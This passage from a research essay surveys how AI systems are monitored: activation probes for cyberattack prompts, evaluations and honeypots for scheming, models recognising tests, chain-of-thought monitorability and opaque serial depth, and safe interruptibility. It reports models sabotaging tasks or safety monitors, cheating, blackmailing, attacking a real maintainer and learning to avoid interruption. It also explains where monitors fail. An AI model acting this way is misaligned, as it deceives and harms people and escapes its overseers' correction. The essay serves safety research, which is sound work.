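As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average. An attention mechanism learns which tokens to weight most heavily. An ordinary attention probe takes a single weighted average over the whole prompt.

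| Error | Linear probe | Attention probe | Sliding-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
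| Attacks over several messages missed | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

None of these probes had been trained on long prompts. The simple linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks, although a linear probe had looked almost perfect in the 2025 experiment. The two tests differ in several ways, including the kind of harm and how the probe combined tokens, but the contrast is a reason not to trust a high score from one dataset. Under the 2018 division, this is a robustness problem in the monitor itself. The sliding window solved the problem for long prompts but did little against attacks disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

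Training an attention probe on long prompts also helped. It missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute. The researchers also searched about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The best design performed about as well as the sliding-window probe. When they used AlphaEvolve to generate attacks for testing, it sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the servers. This was a specification failure, because the scoring treated a missing response as a success.

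When attacks are rare, even a probe with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms, so it matters what the operator does with an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the rest are ordinary short prompts. Out of a million prompts, the sliding-window probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only one alarm in 78 would be genuine.

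The probe can serve as a first filter. The system passes prompts with very low scores, treats those with very high scores as attacks, and sends only the rest to a language model to judge. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. Some combinations had lower error rates than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error overlap considerably, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

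These probes fit the 2018 description of monitoring only in part. They use Gemini's activations to detect what a user wants, and the experiments did not test whether a probe can detect Gemini itself planning something harmful. They also give the operator very little understanding of how the model works. A score of 0.97 may justify blocking a request, but the operator can use that score without knowing how the model represents cyberattacks.

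### The case for understanding the whole network

Advocates of a more ambitious approach think researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares the alternatives to two ways of fixing software. A programmer can make a program print a few values and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger to inspect its state directly. The debugger often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were false, including some they did not know they had made. A probe is like a printed value because it measures only what someone built it to measure.

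The essay's other main argument is that advanced AI may differ greatly from current models, and a method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning when the models change. People who understand why the method works are more likely to see the failure coming.

As evidence of progress, the essay cites research on circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Newer work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models trained specially to be easy to interpret. The essay acknowledges that this complicates the comparison and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

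One sceptic replied that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Even answering one narrow question perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could overturn the answer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation people can grasp. These are good objections to the goal of understanding a model completely, but weaker objections to the claim that looking inside a model can reveal things its behaviour hides.

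Anthropic published evidence for that more modest claim in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.). The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description presumably captures something about it. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, because without this step some descriptions became gibberish. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

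The researchers used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests as tests. In one set, the model had opportunities to take destructive actions while writing code. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16% of these cases the descriptions showed signs of awareness of being tested, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in conversations with real users.

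There is no independent record of how a model represents its situation, so the researchers checked the method indirectly. When they altered the activations to make the model represent its situation as a test, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried. It fell when they altered the activations in the opposite direction, and rewriting prompts to be more realistic never raised it. These results are evidence that the measure rises and falls when it should, but not that its size is accurate. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any one description mentioned a test, so 16% is not the model's estimate of the chance that it was in a test.

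An arithmetic problem provides a clearer example of a mechanism. The model had to solve it with a tool, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Judging from the output alone, it could have been lying about the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output.

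The descriptions are less trustworthy than this case might suggest. They often include invented details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. False claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than false quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on themes that recur across several tokens and look for independent confirmation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of interpretability's turn towards practical tasks, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description. This objection is fair, since the method uses one poorly understood network to describe another.

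The method did help in a test where the right answer was known. The researchers gave an AI auditor a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, for example by putting chocolate into recipes. Without access to the training data, auditors using the method identified the underlying motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it. Because the method generates hundreds of tokens about each activation, using it to monitor a busy service would take too much compute. For now it is useful for investigating a model before release, while probes can run on every prompt.

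### Steering a model through its activations

Activations can also be changed. In the simplest kind of steering, researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, subtract one activation from the other to get a direction v, and then add a multiple of v while the model is working:

x′ = x + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever distinguishes the first prompt from the second, and a negative α weakens it.

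Anthropic used this technique before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) emphasised in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

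The Sonnet case resembles the gridworld with the yellow tile. The experimenters there could remove the supervisor, but Anthropic could not make an artificial test real, so it reduced the model's internal signal that it was in a test. It could then compare two runs, which Schneider's mechanisms cannot do. Steering can have side effects, however, and Google DeepMind warns that researchers have to check that these are not causing the change in behaviour. Some of the 8% could reflect disruption, and some of the model's recognition of tests may have remained.

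This use of steering has features of both monitoring and enforcement as the 2018 account defines them. It changes what the model does, as enforcement would, but its purpose is to learn how the model behaves. The same operation could also serve as enforcement if an operator used it in a running service to suppress a dangerous tendency. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, makes this combination an explicit goal in *On Optimism for Interpretability*: find problems inside models, trace their causes and edit them out.

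Steering is the best technical reason so far for treating understanding and correction as one subject, because the same internal direction can sometimes both reveal a tendency and change it. But the link is unreliable, since a probe only has to find a direction that accompanies a behaviour, and pushing along that direction may do nothing if the model does not use it. Even directions that do affect behaviour may give only crude control. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Claude was completing a couplet and appeared to be planning to rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of its activation to mention a mouse and turned the edit into a steering direction. This changed the rhyme about half the time, a success rate that would be unacceptable for an off-switch.

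### A field with its own goals

Interpretability benefited a lot from developing separately from enforcement. According to Kramár and colleagues, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what information different layers of a network contain, and researchers only later turned them into safety monitors. Open-ended research also showed that language models plan rhymes in advance and represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Researchers asked only to build better monitors would have had little reason to look for either.

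The drawback was that the field could go for a long time without knowing whether its tools were good enough. Reconstruction error provides no standard for this, whereas a monitor built for a particular response can be judged by how well it supports that response. For example, to choose a threshold for the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a security question less heavily than a miss. Those weights depend on how much blocking a request harms the user, so the design of the monitor already takes the response into account.

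The pragmatic turn restored some of this discipline but did not reunite monitoring with enforcement, because its tasks, such as uncovering hidden goals and explaining strange behaviour, need not lead to any particular intervention. Some critics think it gives up too much. One reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding results within ten years would steer people away from similar discoveries. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do. That seems reasonable for a company that needs monitors now, but it would be a poor rule for the whole field, because probes themselves came from basic research.

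Interpretability and the monitoring of AI agents are now separate areas of work at Google DeepMind. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), the monitoring programme relies heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A key goal of the interpretability team is to prepare for future models whose reasoning people can no longer read.

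## Evaluations and written reasoning: monitoring a model from the outside

Behavioural inspection means putting a system in a range of situations, recording what it does, and predicting what it will do in others. It requires no access to the model's activations. The prediction is the least reliable step because many policies fit any finite set of observations. A robotic vacuum cleaner that has steered around 500 vases may have learned to avoid fragile objects, or only tall ones.

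### What passing a test shows

If the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet, testers can use statistics to put a limit on how wrong the prediction is likely to be. A system that fails in a fraction p of situations has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing all n independent tests. For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this is about 5%, so if the system passes all 1,000 tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That failure rate may be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner, but if one action in a million is catastrophic, 1,000 tests will miss the problem 99.9% of the time.

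Tests are also rarely a random sample. The agents that Leike and colleagues trained took the long route around the yellow tile only when a supervisor was there to deduct 30 points. A tester who ran ten random episodes would almost certainly see an agent cross the tile, because the chance of the supervisor being present in all ten is 1 in 1,024. A tester who included the supervisor in every episode would never see this behavior.

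Leike and colleagues suggested two remedies. The first is to penalise the agent in proportion to the mutual information between its actions and the supervisor's presence, meaning how much an observer could learn about one from the other. An agent that takes the short route only when unwatched reveals one bit, because its route shows whether the supervisor is there, while an agent that always takes the same route reveals nothing. The penalty alone doesn't favour the long route, but an agent that always took the short one would lose 30 points in half of its episodes.

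The other remedy is random inspection, an idea taken from Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose inmates always feel watched. If the agent can't tell when someone is inspecting it, and inspections happen in a fraction q of episodes, it loses an average of 30q points by stepping on the yellow tile. If the short route saves four steps, and therefore four points, inspecting more than about 13% of episodes makes the long route the better choice. This works only if inspected and uninspected episodes look the same to the agent, which has been hard to arrange for language models.

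### Machine Theory of Mind

A test is usually designed to answer one narrow question about an agent. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind took a more general approach, training a neural network, the observer, to watch an unfamiliar agent and predict its behaviour. They pointed out that people understand one another without estimating the activity of anyone's neurons, and thought a model of an agent should be judged by how useful it is for prediction and planning.

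The observer has three parts. The first turns recordings of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that summarises its character. The second does the same for the agent's moves so far in the current episode, to represent its state of mind. The third combines both lists with the current state of the grid and predicts the agent's next move, the object it will eventually take, and the cells it will visit. The observer has no access to the agent's reward function or its network.

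In the main experiment, the observer learned from 120 agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind and received only their last action and reward, some could see nearby cells but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Each agent also favoured one of four objects. The researchers then tested the observer on another 120 agents of the same three kinds, trained from different random starting points.

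The observer worked out each agent's type from its past behaviour. It predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall and then turn, and that agents with sight and memory would explore the interior. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following the wall on its right and one that followed the wall on its left.

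The researchers also adapted a test from child psychology, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the child has to say where the owner will look. In the grid, objects sometimes swapped places while an agent was too far away to see it, and the agent carried on as if nothing had moved. The observer, which could see the whole grid, predicted this mistake even when its training data contained no swaps. But it judged the limits of the agent's sight imprecisely, and predicted that distant swaps would have some effect.

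This method has a serious weakness for monitoring, because it would probably do worst on an agent unlike any in its training data, which is when an operator most needs a warning. The 120 test agents were new individuals, but of the same kinds as the agents used in training. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, an observer trained on one kind predicted that kind better than others. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a later version that predicted where an agent wanted to go with over 80% accuracy, but that test also used simple agents and targets.

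### From capabilities to tendencies

Most research on the behaviour of language models has used evaluations, which are tests designed to measure something specific. In 2023, a DeepMind-led paper on extreme risks distinguished evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which test what a model can do, from evaluations of alignment, which test what it tends to do. In 2024, DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and reasoning about themselves. It found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

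A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given a poor prompt or the wrong tools. Capability tests are still attractive because a model without the necessary abilities is safe in one respect whatever its goals. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues applied this idea to scheming, which they define as knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's intentions. They tested two kinds of reasoning ability that they believe a model would need to scheme.

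That argument no longer holds once models have the abilities, and developers then need evidence about what the models tend to do. (Companies also set duties that apply when capability results exceed certain thresholds.) *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, May 2026) presents a framework that tests whether AI agents sabotage the work people give them. It builds on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a language model acts as an auditor and simulates a situation for the model under test.

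Google DeepMind's researchers thought that Petri's auditors pushed models too hard. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Petri sometimes writes misaligned reasoning at the start of the model's response, which reveals little about what the model would do unprompted. Gram therefore has a mode in which the auditor only simulates the setting and observes, as well as a "red team" mode closer to Petri's default. Gram uses 17 scenarios about coding and research. In some, a misaligned AI would have a reason to preserve itself or seek power. In others, sabotage would help with a legitimate task but break a limit the user hadn't stated.

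Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulations, and in up to 8% with the red-team auditor. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the cases to overeagerness. Some models treated the scenario as fiction and played along, and others pursued a goal so hard that they ignored its implicit limits. Making the simulations more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate close to zero.

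Gram also includes an investigator, an AI agent that tries to find out why a model misbehaved. It first rebuilds the situation as a fixed environment in which the behaviour recurs reliably, then changes one detail at a time. In one scenario, Gemini was asked to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and it sabotaged the task 6.2% of the time. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the rate fell to 0.2%. This behavioural experiment identifies a cause without any access to the network, which people usually expect to require interpretability.

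In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers argued that excessive sensitivity to trigger phrases is effectively a misalignment problem, rather than just a fault in the wording, because people will never manage to avoid all such phrases. That seems right, since an operator can't control every sentence in every spreadsheet that an agent reads.

### Honeypots in real code

In computer security, a honeypot is a system that defenders set up to lure and detect attackers. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an AI version that is narrower than Gram but more realistic. The researchers took coding tasks from Google's own alignment research, without adding any vulnerabilities. They chose tasks that would give a misaligned model an opportunity to weaken its safeguards, which a model simply doing its job would have no reason to do.

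In one task, the model reviews a series of code changes, including an upgrade to a monitor that detects scheming in models like itself. The model could sabotage the monitor by finding an excuse to reverse the upgrade. In another type of task, a coding agent has to add a feature to safety software and can work in a sandbox with the usual developer tools.

The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.0 Pro Preview and 3.0 Flash, and none of them schemed without special prompting. The researchers also tried ten prompts that encouraged the models to be aware of their situation or to pursue goals. Without an added hidden goal, only two of these led to any scheming, and only in 3.1 Pro Preview.

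A test that never detects scheming might be broken. To check, the researchers gave 3.1 Pro Preview hidden goals, such as winning legal personhood for language models, and prompted it to act on its own initiative. The model then schemed more often on every honeypot than it did in the baseline settings. The tests can therefore detect at least this kind of misalignment, though a model that schemes on instruction may be easier to catch than one that learned to scheme in training.

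Unprompted sabotage of a monitor is strong evidence that a model is misaligned, but leaving the monitor alone is weaker evidence of alignment, because the model may be waiting for a better opportunity. Shah and Farquhar guess that honeypots are unlikely to catch very competent schemers but may catch early ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported a similar limit. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no sabotage of research in four models, but AISI warned in its account of the work that sophisticated models might commit sabotage only when confident of success.

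Researchers can learn how much an audit misses by testing it on models they have trained to misbehave. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models at Anthropic to sabotage the company, but not to hide it, and then ran the company's usual pre-release checks. A person working with an automated auditor identified the three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Five models is a small sample, and these were the easy cases. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. An AI investigator can try to uncover these behaviours with different tools. Some tools only vary the prompts, while others inspect or alter the activations, so researchers can compare inspection from the outside and the inside on the same problem.

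### Models that recognise tests

The gridworld agent learned about the supervisor from a clearly marked signal, but language models have to infer from the text whether they are being tested, and they are increasingly good at it. This awareness can have a large effect on behaviour, as Anthropic found when it weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signal for being tested. In another experiment, covert behaviour increased when researchers removed the parts of a model's written reasoning that mentioned being tested, according to a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

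Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* shows that it isn't safe to assume the real rate of misbehaviour is at least as high as the measured one, even though the results above suggest doing so. The researchers ran Gemini in three public test environments and used another language model to judge, from Gemini's full reasoning, whether Gemini had noticed that a situation was artificial. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it had clearly noticed as it did overall.

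Gemini misbehaved less when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more when it took the situation for a puzzle or a piece of fiction.

One of the environments shows why it is easy to mistake the test for a puzzle. The model has 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program replies "higher" or "lower", but 30% of these replies are false. If the replies were all true, ten guesses would almost always be enough. With the noise, each reply carries at most 0.12 bits of information, so 15 replies carry less than two of the ten bits needed to identify the number, and an honest player will usually fail. But the model can also explore the computer, and it can open the file that contains the answer or switch off the noise. The model is instructed not to cheat. Gemini often did, although somewhat less when it was told that it could give up.

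In another environment, a fictional company is about to wipe an AI, which has found evidence that the executive responsible is having an affair. In one run, Gemini described the setup in its reasoning as a classic puzzle whose solution was blackmail. If the setup were just a puzzle, choosing blackmail would be no worse than playing a villain on stage. In some other runs, Gemini's reasoning was confused, and it identified the scenario as a test of AI ethics but falsified data anyway.

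Google DeepMind does not claim to have shown that these interpretations caused the behaviour. A model might choose an unethical action first and then justify it by calling the situation a puzzle. The researchers think this unlikely, because such tests usually score actions and the excuse would gain the model nothing. Either way, the rate of misbehaviour in use could be higher or lower than the measured rate. A model that treats serious situations as puzzles could also do so in deployment, whenever a real situation looks like one.

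The obvious response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make its simulations harder to recognise. AISI built its sabotage evaluation on Petri and adapted it to resemble a coding agent's normal working environment. In direct comparisons, this version looked less like a test than standard Petri 74% of the time. *AutoHoney* automates the creation of honeypots in production code.

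How well this has worked depends on how researchers measure awareness of being tested. In the honeypots, Gemini rarely mentioned being tested. A reader pointed out that AISI had found much higher awareness by showing models a test transcript alongside a comparable one from real use and asking which was which. A Google DeepMind researcher expected Gemini to score higher on that measure too, but regarded it as an upper bound, because picking out the test from two transcripts is much easier than recognizing a single situation as a test without being prompted.

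Sometimes the situation is real, whatever the model believes about it. In the summer of 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AISI found AI agents trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project and creating fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

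AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Mythos 5 attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A mistaken belief that nothing was real therefore probably doesn't fully explain the attacks, unless the model didn't believe what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so their better record is hard to interpret.

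### Reading a model's reasoning

Many of these findings rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It is hard to classify as an inside or outside view of the model. A monitor can read it as ordinary text, without access to the network, but it is also part of the computation, because the model uses it as input for what it writes next. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe chain-of-thought monitoring as a complement to interpretability.

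The main reason to trust it comes from how transformers work. The transformer is the design behind most current language models. It passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but it can't move from a higher layer back to a lower one. The only way for the model to feed a finished result into its first layer is to write it down as a token. This leads to what Shah and Farquhar call the necessity argument:

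1. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before it writes a token.
2. Some tasks require more consecutive steps than that.
3. To complete such a task, the model has to write down intermediate results.
4. The text therefore contains information that the answer depended on.

Similarly, most people can multiply 6 by 7 in their heads but need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and anyone who reads what they wrote can follow the calculation.

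The standard objection to monitoring written reasoning is that it can be unfaithful, since a model may leave out the real reason for its answer or give one that played no part in it. According to Shah and Farquhar, this was the prevailing view when their team started its empirical work on monitoring, and many people inferred that the text was useless for safety. They accept that models are often unfaithful, but say this mostly happens on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without writing anything, whereas many of the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour would take a lot of planning. Their team's experiments supported this view, since models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning.

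The disagreement is then about how much reasoning a harmful act requires. Quietly sabotaging a research project for weeks probably requires a lot, but recognising a test may require almost none. That would explain how Claude Opus 4.6 could show internal signs of recognising tests without writing about it. The necessity argument gives no assurance about bad decisions that a model can reach in a single pass through its layers.

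It also shows only that the information is in the text, not that people can understand it. Researchers expect people to understand it because models first learn to write by imitating people, so words in a chain of thought tend to keep their ordinary meanings. Later training can weaken this tendency, because reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not anyone can read it.

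Developers could try to correct the reasoning directly, for example by penalising a model whenever its text reveals a bad intention. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, advise caution about any training on the chain of thought, because it can make the text less useful to monitors. The model might learn to leave out the revealing sentence but keep the intention. This makes monitoring and correction hard to combine, since using a monitor's findings to correct the model can make the monitor less effective.

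Researchers can measure how informative a model's written reasoning is by asking a monitor questions whose answers they already know. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes three types of test. In the first, researchers change the prompt in some runs, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning which runs they changed. In the second, it has to identify the steps by which the model reached a correct answer. In the third, it has to predict some property of the final response.

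*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors that saw only a model's actions did much worse than monitors that read its reasoning. The models, called Ouro, are looped: they run each token through the same layers several times before writing anything. On one task about legal judgments, the action-only monitor's score for the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 93 with four loops to 69 with six and 32 with eight. For the 2.6-billion-parameter model, it rose slightly, from 96 to 99. Monitors that read the reasoning held up better. Their scores stayed fairly stable on five kinds of task, but fell with more loops on one kind when the researchers made the conditions harder.

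### Opaque serial depth

The necessity argument depends on how many steps a model can take before it has to write something. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this as opaque serial depth. They treat a model's computation as a network of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers as input. They mark some points in the network as interpretable, such as the tokens of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between interpretable points, measured in the shallowest network of reasonable size that computes the same thing.

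The measure counts consecutive steps, regardless of how many operations run in parallel within each step. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding n numbers this way takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small neural network with one input, two hidden layers of four nodes each, and one output:

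- In the first layer, each node multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU function (1 step), for a total of 2.
- In the second, each node multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the results (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the results (2 steps), for a total of 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. A better arrangement might do the same computation in fewer steps, but finding the best one is usually infeasible.

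For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth bounds range from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Text length has little effect. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. The researchers also released a program that estimates the depth of a new design in seconds, whereas calculating it by hand can take several hours. The program's bounds are about 28% higher than those the researchers calculated by hand.

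The model's design matters far more than its size. In the following table, which omits constant factors, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values in each activation, and C the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
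| Transformer that reasons in activations instead of text | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Any model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The design in the third row, often called latent reasoning, worries safety researchers most. The model feeds its final activations back into its first layer without turning them into words, so a thousand steps of reasoning form one unbroken hidden computation.

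It matters a great deal which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding this takes judgement. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a more specific rule. For a point to count, the model must have learned to produce human-understandable output there by imitating material such as text or code. Developers must not have added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens with no established meaning, or changed the model so that it treats the words as a code for something else, such as its own activations.

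Under this rule, anyone who knows the design and the training plan can calculate the depth before training begins. For a standard transformer it is roughly:

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, activations of 8,192 values and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If the same model took 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, its depth would be over 5 million. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years because developers have made models reason for longer instead of making them much deeper.

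A low depth limits how much thinking a model can do without writing, but it doesn't show whether the writing is honest or readable. By design, the measure does not change if reinforcement learning turns the written reasoning into gibberish. A high depth can also mislead. Sheffield and colleagues consider the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long sequences of very small calculations. They recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning.

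Those tests found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the company's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear but that a deeper design could be an important part of it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out latent reasoning on the scale of the example above, but the depth may still have increased meaningfully. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold jump from those models is possible.

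If written reasoning stops being informative, Shah and Farquhar expect Google DeepMind to rely next on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned.

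## Interruptibility: learning that ignores interruptions

Interrupting an agent changes what it experiences, so an agent that is still learning may learn to avoid further interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying matters more, so the designers set its reward at 1 and the reward for sorting at 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down outside and bring it inside, which earns the robot nothing.

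Without interruptions, the robot earns 1 for going outside and 0.6 for staying in to sort, so going outside is better. When a person interrupts half of its trips outside and those trips earn nothing, the average reward for going outside falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. The designers chose the right rewards and still want the boxes carried in, but the training data records the person's interventions as if they were part of the task.

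Deleting the interrupted trips from the data is not a safe remedy because, as Orseau and Armstrong warn, it can introduce its own bias. If the person intervened only in the rain, for example, the robot would have no experience of rain to learn from.

### Overriding the agent's choice

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to override the agent's choice of action and leave its observations and rewards alone. In the agent's data, it then looks as if the agent had decided to stop. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

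- I(s), a number from 0 to 1, says whether an interruption should begin in state s, for instance because someone has pressed a button.
- π_INT is the policy that the scheme imposes, such as "stand still" or "step back from the cliff".
- θ is an upper limit on the probability that the interruption takes effect.

The interruption operator mixes the imposed policy with the agent's own policy, π:

INT(π)(a | s) = θI(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a | s)

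Suppose a robot near a cliff would walk on with probability 0.8 and turn back with probability 0.2. Someone presses the button, so I = 1, and the imposed policy is always to turn back. If θ = 0.9, the robot walks on with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and turns back with probability 0.92. θ is part of the agent's design and is unrelated to how often people press the button.

A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. Formally, π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is a schedule on which θ rises to 1 and

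V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t → ∞

Both values are calculated from the situation the agent has reached at step t, after learning under interruptions. V* is the future reward it could expect from the best policy for the uninterrupted task, and V is what it could expect from its own policy if the interruptions stopped at that step. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap between V* and V shrink to zero.

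The policy that earns the most reward under interruptions can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove it with an example in which an agent has two actions. In the first state, action a earns 1 and moves the agent to a second state, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps it in the first. In the second state, action a earns 1 again, but the operator may force the agent to take action b, which earns nothing there. The discount factor is 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value.

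- Always taking a, without interruptions, is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.
- If interruptions take effect at least half the time in the second state, the same policy is worth less than 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. The final 0.5 is the value of all later steps at full reward, which is too generous because the interruptions continue.
- Always taking b is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive therefore always takes b. Its gap from the uninterrupted optimum stays at 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 forever, so it fails even the weaker version. The lost reward is small, but the agent never again enters the state where the operator can interrupt it.

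### Q-learning, Sarsa and a one-line repair

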